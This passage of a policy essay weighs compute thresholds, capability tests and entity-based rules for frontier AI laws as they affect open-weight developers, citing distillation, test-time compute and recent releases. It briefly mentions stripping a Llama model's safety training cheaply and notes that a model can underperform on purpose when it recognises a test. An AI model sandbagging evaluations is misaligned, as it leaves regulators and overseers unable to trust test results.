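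The simplest is better algorithms. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reports that K3's training method is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's. One reason is that three-quarters of the layers that relate words to each other now keep a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones. A K3 trained with 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore be about as good as a K2-style model trained with 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but only the smaller number counts under the law.

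Distillation also saves compute. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of which they had generated with the much larger R1. The fine-tuned model solved 73 per cent of the problems in a mathematics competition. When they trained the same Alibaba model by reinforcement learning, without R1's answers, it solved 47 per cent. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training on them once would take 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP and cost about $1,100.

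A threshold based on training compute cannot account for the computation users add later, which can make up for less training. Snell, Lee and colleagues found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) that a small model with extra computation could beat one 14 times its size, though only on problems the small model already solved some of the time. Repeated attempts have a similar effect when answers are easy to check. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Hackers can use this approach because they can see whether an attack has worked. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

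Released weights are also cheap to modify. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports removing the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in 30 minutes on a single chip, which costs $1 at $2 an hour. This made more of the model's capabilities available to criminals, but did not make the model more capable. Further training can add abilities. Mistral says that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 per cent. That training was not cheap, but others can now continue it from the published weights.

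### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

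Sources disagree about how much distillation explains the small gap between Chinese and American models. In the Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three may have an interest in the answer, since the first view supports a crackdown on distillation and the second makes one seem less useful.

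The second view fits the public evidence better. Distillation from an American model doesn't explain the efficiency of K3's new architecture. Moonshot did use distillation in the last stage of K3's training, but from nine specialised models it had built itself. Companies that aren't among the six accused have also built leading open models. Mistral Large 4 roughly ties with GLM-5.3 on one coding index, and Amazon's Ergo beats every Chinese model on Amazon's private software tasks. Neither comparison proves much about how Moonshot trained K3, particularly as Amazon has far more chips.

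Measuring how much distillation matters would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do. Until one of them does, it would be unwise to assume that stopping distillation would restore a gap of a year or more. But distillation helped the 32-billion-parameter model too much to be dismissed as unimportant.

### First filter or bad measure

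Heim and Koessler want to use compute only as a first filter, and don't claim that it measures danger. They favour it partly because a developer usually can't reduce it without making its model worse. Such a filter can include many harmless models if the first examination takes little effort, but it should rarely miss a dangerous one.

Sara Hooker, who then led a research group at the AI company Cohere, argues against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. For example, Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also finds little scientific justification for the particular numbers that lawmakers chose. If lawmakers must use compute, she would prefer a threshold that changes as the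 field does, combined with other measures of risk.

The estimates for open models mostly support Hooker. The EU's threshold covers Nemotron-4 340B, a 2024 model far behind today's, but misses Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scores 20 points higher on Epoch's index. Heim and Koessler could reply that a threshold that misses too many models should be lowered. A threshold of 4 × 10^24 would cover both Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but a training run of that size costs only about $5.6 million in chip time, so the $5 million duty from the earlier example would nearly double its cost. A lower threshold is therefore fair to small open developers only if the requirements it triggers are cheap to meet, such as a notification and a short test.

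A moving threshold would have the opposite effect. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* finds that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year. If Grok 4 is the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, above every open model in the table. Open developers would be exempt. But a downloaded model could break into a hospital's network without being the best in the world, and the threshold would miss any model that became dangerous while the closed leaders moved further ahead.

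The European Commission accepts part of Hooker's criticism. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission considers training compute the most suitable measure for now but an imperfect proxy, and may change its approach. It can also designate a model below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act as introduced is less flexible, because the regulator could raise its thresholds but not lower them. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. An open developer could then publish a model as capable as those the law now covers without having any duties under it. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small developers from a regulator who wants to extend the law to them, but Congress would have to act again if models below the thresholds became dangerous.

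### Tests of capability, and rules for companies

Testing what models can do avoids the worst mistakes of a compute threshold. Nemotron-4 would be free of extra duties, and Kimi K2.5 would at least be examined closely. This would help open developers whose models are large but unremarkable, though any that had trained a very capable model using little compute would lose their current exemption.

The drawback of a capability threshold is that a developer cannot know whether the law covers its model until somebody has tested it. A laboratory that spends $5 million on a model might have to pay for an expensive biology test to find out that it has no further duties. Results also depend on how hard the testers try and how much computation they allow, and a model can do worse on purpose if it recognises the test. Testers would also have to fine-tune open-weight models. It would probably be cheapest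 to screen models with a few ordinary benchmarks and have a government laboratory test the ones that do well. A small developer would then pay very little unless its model was unusually capable.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Frontier rules would apply to developers that spend heavily on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a single model is a poor target because companies keep changing their models and combining them with other software. Some dangers also arise inside the company before it releases anything. A regulator that supervises the whole company can look at its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions.

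Most open-weight developers would welcome such a trigger. A university, a start-up or anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model would be far below it, however much compute the original model took to train. Meta and Amazon would be covered, but they could easily afford the staff needed to comply. However, a rule based on spending would miss a company that spends $50 million and distils a much more expensive model, and the most worrying open release might come from such a company. Supervising a company also becomes less useful once it has published the weights, because its security and management no longer affect what happens to the model.

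Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes a July post in which Ball called a world dominated by open-weight models "a dystopian hellscape." In 2025, by contrast, Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their risks. But the proposal with Ramakrishnan predates the new job and would put more duties on OpenAI than on almost any open developer.

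A law can combine these approaches. The FRONTIER Act partly does so already, with tiers based on compute, revenue and AI spending, but it has no way to cover a small company whose model turns out to be dangerous. A capability test could bring in such companies if the extra duties applied only to the dangerous model and the government paid for the test.

### Whether open releases have fallen

Critics predict that frontier laws will lead developers to publish fewer open models. The evidence so far is against a large effect. Keenable's *Thirteen open-weight models over 30B now ship permissively* counts 13 sizeable models released between February and August 2026 with public weights, permissive licences and a reported score on a common science test. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026. Releases therefore continued after both took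 effect, though there is no matching count from before the laws to show whether the number increased.

More releases came after the EU gained the power to impose fines in August 2026. Meta published Muse Spark Open in mid-October, and Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at the end of that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November and Ergo on 1 December. Open models have also become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

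One pattern fits the critics' prediction. Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B, three of the four open models that Epoch puts above 10^25, all came out in June and July 2024, just before the AI Act entered into force. For most of the next two years, leading open models stayed at around 4 to 7 × 10^24, possibly because developers were avoiding the threshold.

A change in design is the more likely explanation. Llama 3.1 405B uses all of its parameters for every token. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026), which makes it much cheaper to train and run. Chinese companies short of chips had good reason to prefer this design regardless of European law. If they had been trying to stay just below the threshold, more of their models would probably be at 9 × 10^24 than at 4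 × 10^24. Kimi K3 is also evidence against avoidance, since it may well be above the threshold and its developers argue that open models need larger training runs to keep up.

The laws may have affected the timing and terms of releases more than their number. Franzen reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before it published Large 4's weights. This is close to what a cautious regulator might ask for, and Mistral also used the time to improve the model. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, but it also wants to sell to governments and banks, so it might have held the testing period without any law.

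### Meta's change of strategy

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* describes as a pivot away from the company's earlier strategy. Meta did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data. Its move towards closed models looks at first like the best evidence for the critics, particularly as it had refused to sign the EU's Code.

But Meta moved back towards openness while the laws were becoming stricter. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller model for consumer hardware, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (NVIDIA, *Muse Glimmer*). Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) then announced the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two desktop computers. Meta gave this model extra safety training because its weights would be public. If Meta had kept Muse Spark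 closed in April because it feared the law, it is hard to see why it would publish a version in October, two months after the Commission could start imposing fines.

Meta now seems to keep its best model closed and publish a weaker one. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, gave security and performance as the reasons for keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Commercial motives are likely too. Muse Spark Open's licence has "limited commercial terms", which let many but not all developers use the model for free. Qiu and colleagues' game predicts this strategy for a company with a strong model it can sell, and it would happen without any safety law. Legal risk could still have influenced the decision about Muse Wonder, but Meta has not said so.

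### Chips and the decision to publish

Limits on chip access make large models harder to train, but they also give developers a reason to publish them. In its report on K3's release, Tom's Hardware notes that Moonshot appears to have relied on Nvidia chips made for export and on chips from another, unnamed supplier. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. With the weights public, other companies could run the model on their own machines, and it could spread well beyond Moonshot's customers.

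Moonshot could give away K3's weights without giving up all its income. It charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for its own K3 service, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* stresses that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute. A company that can charge these prices while giving away its weights can better afford safety tests than the free-model developer in the earlier examples. Its advantage may shrink as other hosts compete to offer the same model at lower prices.

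These commercial and technical causes make it difficult to isolate the effect of the laws, and the American laws have hardly been tested. To test them, an open developer would have to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of about $140 million in chip time, and then choose whether to publish it. Releases below that level can show whether the EU's rules discourage openness, but not whether California's or New York's would.
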